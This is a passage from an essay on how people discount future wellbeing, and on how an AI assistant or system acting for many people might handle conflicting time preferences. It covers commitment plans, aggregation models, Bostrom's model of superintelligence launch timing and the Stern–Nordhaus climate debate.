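But Mara may also have learned something since January. Her boiler may have broken, or a relative may be ill. In Mali, people's choices became less patient in such circumstances, and Dean and Sautmann warn that financial shocks can make someone reverse a choice even when their preferences are consistent. Halevy's experiments also suggest that present bias is not the main reason people change their plans. An assistant that treated every change of mind as weakness would therefore refuse people money when they most needed it.

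The assistant could also be accused of paternalism. The plan is Mara's, but if the assistant enforces it against her wishes, the assistant has decided which of her preferences counts. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue hold that people's departures from standard discounting are not mistakes they want to correct. People are also not always wiser when they plan, because it is easy in January to give up things in June that they do not yet want.

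Some philosophers hold that the stages of one life are as separate as different people, a view Shane Frederick discusses in his dissertation, *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity*. If they are right, Mara's spending in June harms someone else, the retired Mara, which strengthens the case for stopping it. But their view also weakens the January Mara's authority, because she would be giving orders to another person.

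Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that aligning a system with one person's preferences has a clear meaning when those preferences conflict, and propose aligning it with the standards of a good assistant instead. A good human assistant would remind Mara of her plan, ask whether something had changed, and then do as she said. If she had asked in advance for a lock, the assistant would enforce it within limits she had agreed to, such as a waiting period or an exception for emergencies. Mara chose the restriction herself, which largely answers the charge of paternalism. Someone who never sees the problem coming won't ask for a lock, so a reminder may be all that an assistant can properly offer them.

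For shared decisions, a system can sometimes avoid much of people's present bias, without overruling anyone, by consulting them well before the first costs fall due. If a town decides this year about a sea wall that it will pay for next year, β reduces the costs and benefits equally and so cancels out, and only the patient part of each person's preferences affects the ranking. If the town must pay today, β reduces only the benefits and so counts against the wall.

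### Lives now and lives later

Questions about a sum of money next year concern a person's own life, whereas a sea wall that protects a town in 2080 will mostly benefit other people. *Valuing future life and future lives* (Frederick, 2006) distinguishes discounting one's own future wellbeing from discounting the wellbeing of others who will be alive in the future. Someone can neglect their own pension and still care as much about people in 2080 as about people today.

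In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) asked about other people directly, in surveys of about 3,000 US households. In a typical question, the government could afford only one of two equally expensive pollution programmes. One would save 100 lives now, and the other 200 lives in 25 years. A follow-up question used different numbers. The table gives the median respondent's trade-off at each delay.

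| Delay | Later lives that count as much as one life now | Implied yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | 45 | 3.8% |

People differed widely around these medians. Nearly half (47%) would save 100 people today rather than 7,000 in a century. At every delay, about 10% had negative discount rates, meaning they would save fewer people later rather than more people now. Some of them said they felt responsible for future generations.

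The researchers also asked people who always chose the present to explain why. Among those who faced delays of 25 and 50 years, 31% expected technology to provide a way to save people in the future, and 15% said that the future was uncertain. Both are predictions that someone who values all lives equally could make. Another 32% said that one should live day by day, which sounds more like a value.

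The answers also depend heavily on the wording. A later survey put several versions of the question to 401 people, some of which brought considerations such as uncertainty to mind, and the implied discount rates varied widely. With many of the wordings, respondents showed no preference for the present generation. A British survey of nearly 10,000 people offered policies that divided benefits among the respondents' own generation, their children's and their grandchildren's. Only a minority chose the policy that was best for their own generation. This format may have made people think of their own families, so the result does not show that they care equally about strangers a century from now.

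More recent evidence suggests that the preference for present lives is real, at least in some question formats. *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 5,095 Americans, who valued lives less when they belonged to more distant generations and when saving them was less certain. But people may care less about distant generations because they feel less connected to them, not because those generations live later. Many people would also save a neighbour before a stranger on another continent, though both are alive now. A preference for people one feels close to is also a value, but a discount rate describes it badly, because the preference would give less weight to distant strangers alive today and perhaps not to one's own great-grandchildren.

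### The disagreement that remains

Some of the disagreement in these surveys probably comes from values. Cropper and colleagues found that people who discounted money steeply also tended to discount lives steeply, while income made no difference to how they discounted lives. A shortage of cash could explain impatience about money, but it can hardly explain a preference for saving strangers this year rather than later. A general attitude to the future would explain both, but so would a general distrust of predictions or a habit of choosing the immediate option. Economists who know about these confounding factors also still disagree about δ.

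Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much disagreement remains. Growiec and Prettner cite an analysis of many experiments that puts the average person's discount rate at about 33% a year, while models of whole economies usually use about 5%. These figures differ by about 28 percentage points, seven times the difference between Ines and Karl. A method with errors that large cannot show whether two real people differ by four points in how much they care about later wellbeing.

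A system that acts for many people therefore needs to know why they discount as well as how much. If someone discounts at 5% because they forecast rapid growth or fear that a project will fail, they disagree with someone at 1% about facts, and better evidence might settle it. If they would still prefer the earlier benefit when the later one was certain and the later people were no richer, the disagreement is about values, and the system needs some way to deal with it. Asking people directly is difficult. *Older people may place less moral value on the far future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes interviews in which people felt unable to say how much they valued lives in the far future. They could answer when asked to choose between saving one life today and some larger number in 500 years, but answers to questions of that kind change with the wording.

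## When different discount rates become a conflict

People who really do value the future differently are not always in conflict. It depends on whether they have to share the result. Ines and Karl, who discount later wellbeing at 1% and 5% a year, can each have their own pension. An assistant that looks after both can put more money into hers than into his, and neither plan gets in the way of the other. In private choices like this, a system doesn't need an aggregation rule, only a good estimate of what each person wants. (Few choices are entirely private. If Karl retires with nothing, Ines may end up supporting him through her taxes.)

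Other choices concern something people can divide. If the reservoir in the first section supplied metered water to two farms, Karl could draw more in the early years and Ines more in the later ones. The difference between their discount rates is useful here because it lets them trade early water for later water.

The serious conflicts come from indivisible choices, where one outcome applies to everyone. A town either has a sea wall or doesn't. Climate policy is also indivisible, because everyone shares the same atmosphere.

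### Dividing goods between patient and impatient people

*Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2005) shows how a group can divide goods among members who differ in patience. The group receives a known income at each date, cannot store it, and has to decide who consumes how much. A division is efficient if no other would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Every efficient division maximises a weighted sum of the members' discounted lifetime wellbeing, for some choice of weights, but efficiency does not determine what those weights should be.

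Suppose Ines and Karl share a constant income, their wellbeing is the logarithm of what they consume, and the system gives them equal weights. At each date t, it divides the income so as to maximise

e^(−0.01t) · ln c_I + e^(−0.05t) · ln c_K,

where c_I is Ines's consumption and c_K is Karl's. At the best division, a little more consumption adds the same amount to this sum whoever gets it. With logarithmic wellbeing, an extra unit adds 1/c, so e^(−0.01t)/c_I must equal e^(−0.05t)/c_K, and therefore

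c_I / c_K = e^(0.04t).

The two start with equal shares, and then the ratio of Ines's share to the other person's grows by 4% a year, the difference between their discount rates. Ines consumes 88% of the income in year 50 and 98% in year 100.

Gollier and Zeckhauser then ask what discount rate a single person would need in order to value income at different dates as the group does. The answer is a weighted mean of the members' rates:

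group's rate = Σ δᵢTᵢ / Σ Tᵢ.

Here δᵢ is a member's rate of pure time preference, and Tᵢ = −u′/u″ measures how well that member tolerates changes in consumption over time. With logarithmic wellbeing, Tᵢ is the member's consumption, so each person's weight is their share of the income. The group's rate is 3% at the start, when Ines and Karl have equal shares, and falls towards 1% as Ines's share grows.

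The group's rate falls because Karl's share of consumption shrinks over time. Moving some income from year 2 to year 3 affects him nearly as much as Ines, because he still consumes almost half of it. Moving income from year 99 to year 100 affects almost only Ines, so her rate is the right one for judging it. Gollier and Zeckhauser prove that a group's rate falls over time whenever its members have different constant rates and, as economists usually assume, tolerate fluctuations better as they consume more. A group can therefore discount hyperbolically even if none of its members does. In one of their examples, the members' rates average 5%, but the group's rate starts at 7.5% because the impatient members consume the most at first. It falls to 5% after 20 years and about 2% after a century.

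Equal starting weights leave Karl worse off than an even split of the income every year would, because he gets half on the first day and less than half ever after. By his own standards, the plan is as bad as permanently losing 41% of an equal share. This happens because his wellbeing loses weight so quickly that his whole future counts for as much as 20 years at full weight, while Ines's counts for as much as 100. Equal starting weights therefore give her future five times as much total weight as his.

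A system could correct for this by weighting each person in proportion to their discount rate, as Gollier and Zeckhauser do in another example. With logarithmic wellbeing, this gives the same division that Ines and Karl would reach if each owned half of the income and they traded at market prices. Karl then consumes 83% of the income at the start, and Ines does not overtake him until year 40. Both are better off than if they always split the income equally. Karl gains as much as he would if his equal share permanently rose by 29%, and Ines gains as much as she would if hers rose by 19%.

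| Year | Ines's share, equal weights | Group's rate | Ines's share, trade from equal halves | Group's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0% | 17% | 4.3% |
| 25 | 73% | 2.1% | 35% | 3.6% |
| 50 | 88% | 1.5% | 60% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 98% | 1.1% | 92% | 1.3% |

### Why the most patient end up with everything

In both versions, Ines eventually consumes nearly all of the income. Heal and Millner (2013), in *Discounting under Disagreement*, show that the same happens when the group can also save. Their group manages a resource that grows, such as a fishery or a stock of capital, and chooses both how much to consume in total and who consumes it. A member's consumption rises over time if the return on the resource exceeds that member's discount rate, and falls if the return is lower. In the long run, the resource settles at a size where its return equals the lowest discount rate in the group.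 The most patient member's consumption then stays constant, while everyone else's falls toward zero. The group's discount rate approaches the lowest individual rate, however little weight the most patient member had at the start.

Frank Ramsey guessed in 1928 that a society whose members differed in patience would divide into a thrifty class living in bliss and an improvident class living at subsistence. Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980 for a competitive economy in which households cannot borrow against their future wages. The most patient household ends up owning all the capital, and the others live on their wages. If they could borrow without limit, they would pledge their future wages, and their consumption would shrink towards zero.

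There is a good case that this is fair to Karl. If he starts with half and trades, he gets decades of high consumption, which he prefers to the income he gives up. Forbidding the trade would make him and Ines worse off by their own standards. Heal and Millner regard a person's discount rate as a basic ethical judgement, which others may dispute but cannot call incorrect.

That defence is weaker if Karl's measured rate is not a judgement about value. The surveys and experiments in the previous section suggest that many people take early money because they are short of cash or doubt that the later money will come. A system that traded on their measured rates would buy their future income cheaply when they most needed help, which could turn a temporary shortage into lasting poverty.

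The case is weaker still for Karl's descendants, since a plan that runs for a century will outlive him. In year 100, his great-grandchildren will get 8% of the income and Ines's will get 92%, although none of them took part in the bargain. Parents can already do something like this by spending everything they own, but the law in most countries does not let them leave their children debts larger than the estate. A system that divides goods for many people could similarly let them trade away their own future consumption but not their descendants'. This would give up only those gains from trade that one generation makes at another's expense.

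Ines also has reason to worry, because she gives up consumption early and has to trust the system to give her more later. Suppose the system recalculates in year 50 and again gives the two equal weights. Karl's share jumps from 12% back to 50%, and Ines never receives much of what she waited for. Heal and Millner find this disturbing, because repeated recalculation favours impatient people over patient ones. They also admit that it is hard to explain why first-day preferences should govern every later day.

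Their solution is to allow changes only if everyone agrees. An efficient plan will then survive, because any later change that helped someone and harmed nobody could have been made at the start, so the plan would already include it. In year 50, Ines would veto the return to equal shares. This works well between two people who both made the original agreement. It doesn't help Karl's heirs, because they can veto changes to the plan but not the plan itself.

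### When payment can settle a shared choice

Trade can also settle some choices that look indivisible. In the original reservoir example, storing the water for a century instead of releasing it now leaves Ines 268 units better off and Karl 93 units worse off, measured in units today. If Ines can give Karl something they both value equally, any payment between 93 and 268 units makes both of them prefer storage.

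Averaging the two discount factors also favours storage, and the possibility of payment gives this method some support. Both can accept storage if Ines actually pays Karl, but otherwise Karl is simply overruled. Payment is impossible when the winners are not yet born, and it is of little use when people's lives are at stake.

### When to launch a superintelligence

Deciding when to launch a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person, is an extreme case of this kind. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares the launch to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. The launch could kill everyone, or it could advance medicine so far that people stop ageing.

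Bostrom counts only the life-years of people alive today. Before the launch, each person has a 2.5% chance of dying every year, and so can expect to live another 40 years. A successful launch reduces the yearly risk to about 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old, which raises life expectancy to 1,400 years. If the only options were to launch today or never, launching would lengthen people's expected lives as long as the risk of killing everyone was below about 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years.

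But waiting makes the launch safer. Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk at a steady rate, written s here. Another year of waiting brings a year of ordinary life and a safer launch, but some people die in the meantime who might have lived for centuries. The gains and losses balance when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + δ + s),

where m₀ is yearly mortality before the launch and m₁ is yearly mortality after it. The best date is the day the risk reaches p*, or today if it is already lower. (Bostrom writes ρ for δ and r for s.)

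The rate of pure time preference, δ, appears only in the denominator, so a higher δ means people should accept less risk and launch later. A launch risks the next few decades for a chance at many centuries, and discounting reduces the value of the centuries far more. Without discounting, the longer life is worth 35 times as much as the ordinary one. At a 3% discount rate, the longer life is worth 33 undiscounted years and the ordinary life 18, so the ratio is less than two.

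Bostrom also considers the possibility that a superintelligence would make life better as well as longer. If life after the launch is Q times as good as life before it, the acceptable risk becomes

p* = [m₀ + δ − (m₁ + δ)/Q] / (m₀ + δ + s).

Discounting now has two opposing effects. It still shrinks the value of the extra centuries, but it also makes it more costly to wait for a better life. The table shows the best delay for two levels of risk, with and without a doubling in the quality of life. (Bostrom's tables leave out the two figures for a doubled quality of life with no discounting, which follow from the same formula.)

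| Discount rate | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | The same, with life twice as good | Risk 80%, falling 1% a year | The same, with life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years | 14.3 years | 12.9 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years | 49.7 years | 21.9 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years | 102.5 years | 31.4 years |

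If the quality of life doesn't improve after the launch, discounting always delays it. If life becomes twice as good, discounting brings the launch forward when safety research is fairly quick, but still delays it when safety research is slow.

Discounting matters much less if safety research is very fast. If the risk starts at 50% and halves every year, with no gain in quality, people with discount rates from 0% to 5% all want to wait about four years. Bostrom expects safety research to be fastest just after a superintelligence becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system. He therefore favours developing the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before fully deploying it, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

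### Who should want an earlier launch

In a passage on how interests differ, Bostrom writes that, other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch, and he adds people with higher discount rates to the list. The last addition holds only under a condition. In the formula for p*, a higher δ raises the acceptable risk, and so hastens the launch, only if

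Q > 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/s.

When safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year, life after the launch has to be at least 1.2 times as good as life before it. At 1% a year, it has to be 3.4 times as good, and at 0.1% about 25 times. If progress is slow, the choice is close to launching now or never, so the total value of the longer life matters most, and discounting reduces that value. If progress is fast, the choice is about a short delay, and the loss from postponing a better life matters more. Bostrom expects life after a successful launch to be immensely better. If he is right, the claim is true unless safety research is extremely slow.

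Ines and Karl would therefore disagree about the date, and who would launch sooner depends on facts that neither knows. If the risk were 50% and fell by 10% a year, with no gain in quality of life, Ines would wait 10.1 years and Karl 12.5. If life became twice as good, Ines would wait 8.2 years and Karl 5.7. If research were slower, so that the same 50% risk fell by only 1% a year, and quality of life did not improve, Ines would launch at once and Karl would wait 56 years.

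Age can affect someone's preferred launch date more than patience does, so two people with the same values may want very different dates. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, with no discounting and no gain in quality. Someone who expects to live another 10 years would do best with a launch in about four months, while someone who expects to live another 60 years would do best to wait nearly 13 years.

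A system that confused mortality with impatience could also get the direction of someone's preference wrong. The elderly person in the previous section has no pure time preference and a 5% chance of dying each year. A younger person might have a 2.5% chance of dying each year and a δ of 2.5%. Both discount their own future consumption at 5%, and they might answer questions about money in the same way. But on the same assumptions about the launch, the best delay is 4.3 years for the elderly person and 11 years for the younger one.

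A group might also postpone the launch forever because the people in charge change over time. Bostrom notes that present bias could cause this, since someone who always thinks "not today" will never act, but it could also happen without present bias. If the decision always rests with people young and healthy enough to prefer waiting for decades, a new group with the same preference may be in charge when the agreed date arrives.

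### Objections to counting only existing people

Bostrom's critics mostly object to what the model leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom says that it ignores future generations, whose interests were central to much of Bostrom's earlier work. Leaving them out gives their wellbeing zero weight, even when δ is zero. The model also treats a 20% chance of killing everyone as exactly as bad as the certain death of a fifth of the population. For anyone who cares whether humanity has a future, the first is much worse, because the survivors in the second case can still have descendants.

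Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which considers how a choice affects existing people and not who might otherwise have existed. The usual objection to such views is the non-identity problem. A launch date would affect which people are later born, so a person born after a badly timed launch could not complain that another date would have been better for them, because they would not have existed. According to *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, this reasoning seems to permit creating someone with a barely good life instead of a different person with a wonderful one. A growing number of philosophers accept that conclusion, and others have constructed person-affecting views that avoid it, so the problem does not by itself refute Bostrom's approach.

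In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he treats the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complex ethics, and that it is useful to work out the implications of each part separately. He also argues that this view is closer to how societies make decisions than one that gives full weight to everyone who might ever live, because voters and governments care little about people in future millennia, or even about foreigners alive today. A critic replied that governments do plan centuries ahead for nuclear waste, and that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

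The critic's distinction matters because even a fairly small concern for the future changes the results a lot. Another commenter recalculated the model without discounting, assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20%, falling by 10% a year, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch fell from about 19% to about 6%, and life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. Nobody has measured whether people would make this sacrifice, but in this model the case for an early launch depends heavily on their refusing.

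Existing people also want things that life-years do not capture. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the same discussion that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom replies that people's concern for their relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. This is a reasonable answer about relatives who are alive now, but it does not address the wish for humanity to continue.

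Other commenters objected that ordinary medical research might also slow ageing and lengthen lives without a superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify a longer wait. It would also make patience matter more. If medicine alone reduced mortality to the level Bostrom expects from a successful launch, the launch's only remaining benefit might be to make life twice as good. In that case, with a risk of 50%, falling by 10% a year, Ines would wait about 23 years and Karl about 11. The gap between them would grow from two and a half years to twelve, because the risk of dying before the launch would no longer give them both a reason to launch early.

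Haggstrom's last objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Haggstrom concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. Bostrom answered a related complaint from Kulveit, that the model replaces the patient's decision with a planner's, by saying that one can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who ought to make it. That is a fair defence of the calculations, but most of them use one mortality rate and one discount rate for everybody. The date they produce is therefore best for an average person, and many real people would have good reason to reject it.

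## The Stern–Nordhaus debate

The economists who disagreed about climate policy in 2006 had read the same studies, used similar models and accepted the same Ramsey equation, yet one side's estimate of the damage done by a ton of carbon was more than twenty times the other's. A shortage of cash, distrust or poor arithmetic may explain why people in surveys choose earlier payments, but these do not explain the economists' disagreement.

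In 2005, Gordon Brown, then the British finance minister, asked Nicholas Stern to review the economics of climate change. Stern was a senior official and former chief economist of the World Bank, and Ackerman (2007) points out in *Debating Climate Economics* that nothing in this background suggested a radical report. The Stern Review nevertheless concluded that unchecked warming would cost the equivalent of at least 5% of world output every year, indefinitely, and that avoiding the worst of it would cost about 1%. Stern therefore called for strong, immediate action.

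William Nordhaus of Yale had studied the economics of climate change for three decades and later won a Nobel prize for that work. He agreed that warming was a serious problem, but favoured starting with small cuts in emissions and making them deeper over the century.

### Two prices for a ton of carbon

The economist Partha Dasgupta compared the two positions within days of the Review's publication, using figures from Nordhaus. According to Dasgupta (2006), in *Accounting for well-being*, Stern's central estimate was that a ton of carbon emitted at the time did about $310 of damage, while Nordhaus's was about $13. (The text issued at the Review's launch, which the news site Scoop carried, gives a figure of at least $85 per tonne of carbon dioxide. This is the same estimate, because a tonne of carbon produces about 3.7 tonnes of the gas.)

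Stern wanted to stabilise greenhouse gases at the equivalent of about 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The level was then about 430, up from 280 before the Industrial Revolution. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, estimated that this would require cutting emissions by about 3% a year, starting more or less immediately. Nordhaus's best policy in *A Question of Balance* (2008) kept emissions about 15% below their uncontrolled path at first, 25% below by 2050 and 45% below by 2100. Weitzman expected that under gradual policies of this kind, concentrations would pass 600 parts per million within a century and temperatures would keep rising well beyond 3°C.

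Some of the disagreement was about facts. Tol and Yohe (2006) accused Stern of counting risks twice and of assuming that societies would stay equally vulnerable to the climate for two centuries or more. Stern's team rejected the charge of double counting. To see how much the facts mattered, Dasgupta looked at what happened when Nordhaus's model used Stern's rate of pure time preference. The price of carbon rose from $13 to about $150 with no change to the climate science. Adding a more pessimistic worst case raised it to $400, more than Stern's own figure. Changing the weight on later wellbeing therefore had the larger proportional effect, though beliefs about the climate also made a large difference. Dasgupta concluded that Stern's call for immediate action came more from his views on fairness between generations than from any new facts about the climate.

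Nordhaus had earlier raised much the same objections to the work of the economist William Cline, who in 1992 used a discount rate of 1.5% and recommended aggressive cuts. Almost fifteen years of further climate research had not brought the two sides together.

### How much each parameter contributes

Stern set δ at 0.1% and η at 1, and expected consumption per person to grow by 1.3% a year. The Ramsey equation then gives

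r = 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4%.

Nordhaus's 2007 model had a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2. With growth of 2% a year,

r = 1.5 + 2 × 2 = 5.5%.

At these rates, 1,000 units of damage in 100 years count as 247 units today for Stern and 4 for Nordhaus, a ratio of 60. Using a constant 5.5% for Nordhaus exaggerates the difference a little, because growth slows in his model and the discount rate falls with it. If his rate averaged 4% over the century, the damage would count as 18 units.

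The two rates differ by 4.1 percentage points, almost the same as the gap between Ines and Karl. Ines and Karl differ only in pure time preference, but that accounts for only 1.4 points of the gap between Stern and Nordhaus. The other 2.7 points come from the wealth effect, ηg, and so partly from a forecast of growth.

Weitzman reduces the dispute to a single trade. Is it worth giving up 1% of output now to prevent the loss of 5% of output a century from now? Output will have grown by then, so the later loss is larger in absolute terms. The benefit per unit of cost is

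5 × e^(−100(r − g)), where r − g = δ + (η − 1)g.

If η is 1, growth does not affect the result. Future people are richer, so each unit matters less to them, but they also have proportionately more units to lose, so these effects cancel. The table applies Weitzman's formula to mixtures of the two economists' assumptions. A benefit above 1 means the trade is worthwhile.

| Assumptions | r | Value today of 1,000 units in 100 years | Benefit per unit of cost |
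|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 1.4% | 247 | 4.5 |
| Stern, with growth of 2% | 2.1% | 122 | 4.5 |
| Stern, with η = 2 | 2.7% | 67 | 1.2 |
| Stern, with δ = 1.5% | 2.8% | 61 | 1.1 |
| Nordhaus, with δ = 0.1% | 4.1% | 17 | 0.6 |
| Nordhaus | 5.5% | 4 | 0.15 |

Stern would still accept the trade, though only just, if he used Nordhaus's δ, and Nordhaus would still refuse it if he used Stern's. This example is drastically simplified, since it has only two dates and treats the damage as certain, but it suggests that they disagreed about more than whether later people count equally.

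The two later moved closer on η. Smith (2009), in *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates*, quotes a 2008 lecture in which Stern said that, with hindsight, he would have used 2. An η of 2 raises his discount rate to 2.7%. Half of the remaining 2.8-point gap comes from δ, and half from the difference between growth rates of 1.3% and 2%, which is a question of fact.

Dasgupta's test made δ look more important because Nordhaus's parameters were different in 2006. That year he used an η of 1 and a δ that started at 3% and fell to about 1% over three centuries. By 2007 he had halved the starting δ and doubled η. At 2% growth, this raised the discount rate only from 5% to 5.5%, though it looks like a large change of ethical outlook.

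### Deriving the rate from ethics or from markets

Nordhaus could revise δ and η so freely because he used a descriptive method. An economist using this method starts with r, which can be estimated from investors' returns and how much people save, and then looks for values of δ and η that reproduce it. Many pairs give the same r. Weitzman, who thought 6% a reasonable rate, notes that at 2% growth, a δ of 2% with an η of 2 gives 6%, and so does a δ of zero with an η of 3.

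Stern used a prescriptive method, which works in the opposite direction. It starts with judgments about how much later wellbeing should count and how much less an extra unit of consumption is worth to someone richer, then adds a growth forecast to calculate r. Stern held that the date of a person's birth is no reason to give their wellbeing less weight. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, explain that Stern's 0.1% represents only the yearly risk of human extinction, which comes to about 10% over a century. Strictly speaking, then, Stern's rate of pure time preference is zero.

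The best argument for the descriptive method is that money spent on the climate could benefit future people more if it were invested elsewhere. One unit invested at 5.5% grows to 245 units after a century, while one unit spent on a climate project that returns 1.4% a year grows to only 4. Anyone who cares about people in 2106 should prefer the investment that leaves them more. Nordhaus and others therefore thought it fairer and more efficient to build up machinery, skills and other productive capital first, and to spend more on the climate later. Weitzman adds that investments in education and public health in poorer countries often return more than 10% a year.

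This argument shows that a better option exists, but it supports doing less about the climate only if somebody takes that option. No government has set up a fund that will pay 245 units to the people whom warming harms. If today's voters pay less for emissions cuts, they may spend the savings on holidays and cars. Money may also be a poor substitute for what is lost. Weitzman says that air conditioners and sea walls can make up for mild warming, but that it is hard to think of an investment that would compensate people for mass extinctions.

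Descriptive economists also have a democratic argument. Weitzman criticises Stern and Cline for acting like philosopher-kings, settling δ by their own moral reflection instead of trying to infer it from the behaviour of more representative members of society. Economists are supposed to know the difference between their own preferences and other people's. An AI system that acts for many people is open to the same criticism if its designers choose δ for everyone.

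One reply is that market behaviour is evidence about a different question. In the lecture slides *The economics and ethics of Stern discounting*, Hepburn (2007) observes that market rates combine private decisions by people alive now, acting as consumers and producers and usually looking only a few years ahead. He accepts that these rates are relevant, because they reflect what capital could earn elsewhere, but warns against turning revealed preference into "revealed ethics". The survey evidence on saving lives partly supports this distinction, since people often treat benefits to later generations differently from their own money.

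There is also no single market rate of return. Weitzman puts the long-run return, after inflation, at about 7% a year on shares and about 1% on short-term US government debt. The standard theory attributes the difference to risk and sets the extra return on shares equal to ησ², where σ is again the variability of growth. With a σ of 2%, an extra return of 6 percentage points requires an η of 150, and matching the 1% return on safe debt then requires a δ of 151% a year. A person with that δ would care less than a quarter as much about next year as about this one. These values are implausible, and Weitzman calls it a fantasy that economists can simply infer δ and η from market returns.

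A descriptive economist therefore has to choose between market rates, and the choice between 1% and 7% matters even more than the choice between Stern and Nordhaus. In theory, the return on shares is the right rate if the benefits of cutting emissions would rise and fall with the rest of the economy. Most climate models assume they would, because they treat damage as a percentage of output. Weitzman thinks modelers make this assumption more for convenience than from careful thought. Warming mainly harms farms, coasts and wild landscapes, which may depend little on progress in computing or medicine. If the benefits are tied to the economy about half as strongly as the models assume, Weitzman's formula gives a rate of 1.7% for benefits a century away, close to Stern's.

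Stern later replied that critics had misapplied discounting. In the abstract of *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2* (2014), he blames this partly on their neglect of how large the damage could be and partly on problems with market information. The size of the damage matters because severe warming could slow or even reverse growth. If people grew poorer by 1% a year, Nordhaus's δ and η would give a discount rate of −0.5%. Market rates from a century of rising incomes cannot reflect that possibility.

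### Dasgupta's objection to η

Dasgupta accepted Stern's δ but criticized his η. With a δ near zero and a low η, Stern gave nearly equal weight to people living at different times but was much less concerned with equality between rich and poor. He was asking the present generation to make sacrifices for descendants who would probably be much richer.

To bring out how much Stern's values demanded, Dasgupta worked out what they implied for saving. In a simple economy where investment always returns r, the best share of income to save is

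s = (r − δ)/(ηr).

With a return of 4%, a δ of 0.1% and an η of 1, the implied saving rate is 3.9/4, or 97.5%. The British saved about 15% at the time. Dasgupta called the result "patently absurd", and Weitzman made the same objection.

Smith, who worked for the Australian government's climate department, attributed the absurd result to the formula's simple economy, not to Stern's values. In the formula, the return on capital stays at 4% however much capital people accumulate. In reality, a tenth machine usually adds less to a factory's output than the first did. With diminishing returns, saving becomes less attractive as capital builds up, and the best long-run saving rate cannot exceed the share of income that goes to owners of capital, typically about 30%. Smith then ran Nordhaus's own model with Stern's parameters. The best saving rate never exceeded 32%, or 26% with an η of 2. The best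 rate for 2155 was 26% with Stern's original values and 21% with Nordhaus's.

That largely answers the objection about the 97.5% saving rate, but not a stricter version of it. The economist Kenneth Arrow had argued that a sound ethical rule should give acceptable saving rates under any physically possible technology, including one with constant returns. Evidence about saving will not settle whether a moral principle has to pass tests in worlds unlike our own, which is a question for philosophers.

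A high η has awkward implications too. Suppose a rich person could give money to someone who has a fifth as much, but part of it would be lost on the way. For a small transfer, each unit is worth 5^η times as much to the poorer person, so the transfer does good as long as more than 1/5^η of it arrives. If η is 1, up to 80% can be lost. If η is 2, up to 96% can be lost, and if it is 3, more than 99%. Nordhaus had used an η of 3 in an example. Beard and Kaczmarek quote Stern and a colleague, Chris Taylor, putting the last case to him and asking whether he also supported huge transfers from rich to poor today.

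Weitzman made the same charge against Stern, who seemed to want a high η when describing the harm that warming does to the world's poor and a low η when comparing the present with a richer future. Each side had found a real inconsistency in the other's position. These inconsistencies arise because η alone has to represent how much inequality matters between countries, how much it matters between generations, and how much people dislike risk, and someone may hold different views on the three.

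Because η also measures aversion to risk, raising it does not always weaken the case for action. Dasgupta notes that a higher η reduces the weight on future people if they are rich, but increases it if disaster makes them poor. Which effect is larger depends on how likely disaster is.

### Weitzman on catastrophe

Weitzman thought Stern might be right for the wrong reasons. He found Stern's discount rate far too low, but he also thought both sides had concentrated on the middle of the range of possible outcomes when the extremes mattered more. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change expected about 2.8°C of further warming over the next century. From the spread of its projections, Weitzman inferred a chance of about 3% that warming would exceed 6°C, a change with no parallel in tens of millions of years. On this view, spending on emissions cuts is insurance against extreme warming,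 and its average return is a poor guide to whether it is worthwhile.

The mathematical version of the argument starts with the value of one guaranteed unit of future consumption. If economists know exactly how growth varies, this value is finite and easy to calculate. But they have to estimate the variation from limited experience, and allowing for errors in the estimate makes extreme outcomes more probable. Under the usual assumptions about wellbeing, those outcomes dominate the calculation and make the unit's expected value infinite, whatever the discount rate.

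An infinite value would justify spending almost everything on preventing almost any possible catastrophe, so some part of the model must change. Nordhaus replied in 2009 that the result depends on special assumptions, including that losing the last of one's consumption is infinitely bad. Weitzman did not take the result literally, and presented it as a reason for modellers to explain why they ignore disasters.

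He did not endorse Stern's programme either. He suggested raising carbon taxes steadily while spending seriously on early detection of a runaway disaster and on emergency responses. If the evidence became alarming, governments could declare what he called all-out war on emissions in ten or twenty years. Stern thought clear warnings would come too late for this. This disagreement is about how the climate behaves and how well scientists can monitor it, so better evidence could settle it, unlike the dispute over δ.

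### What other experts recommend

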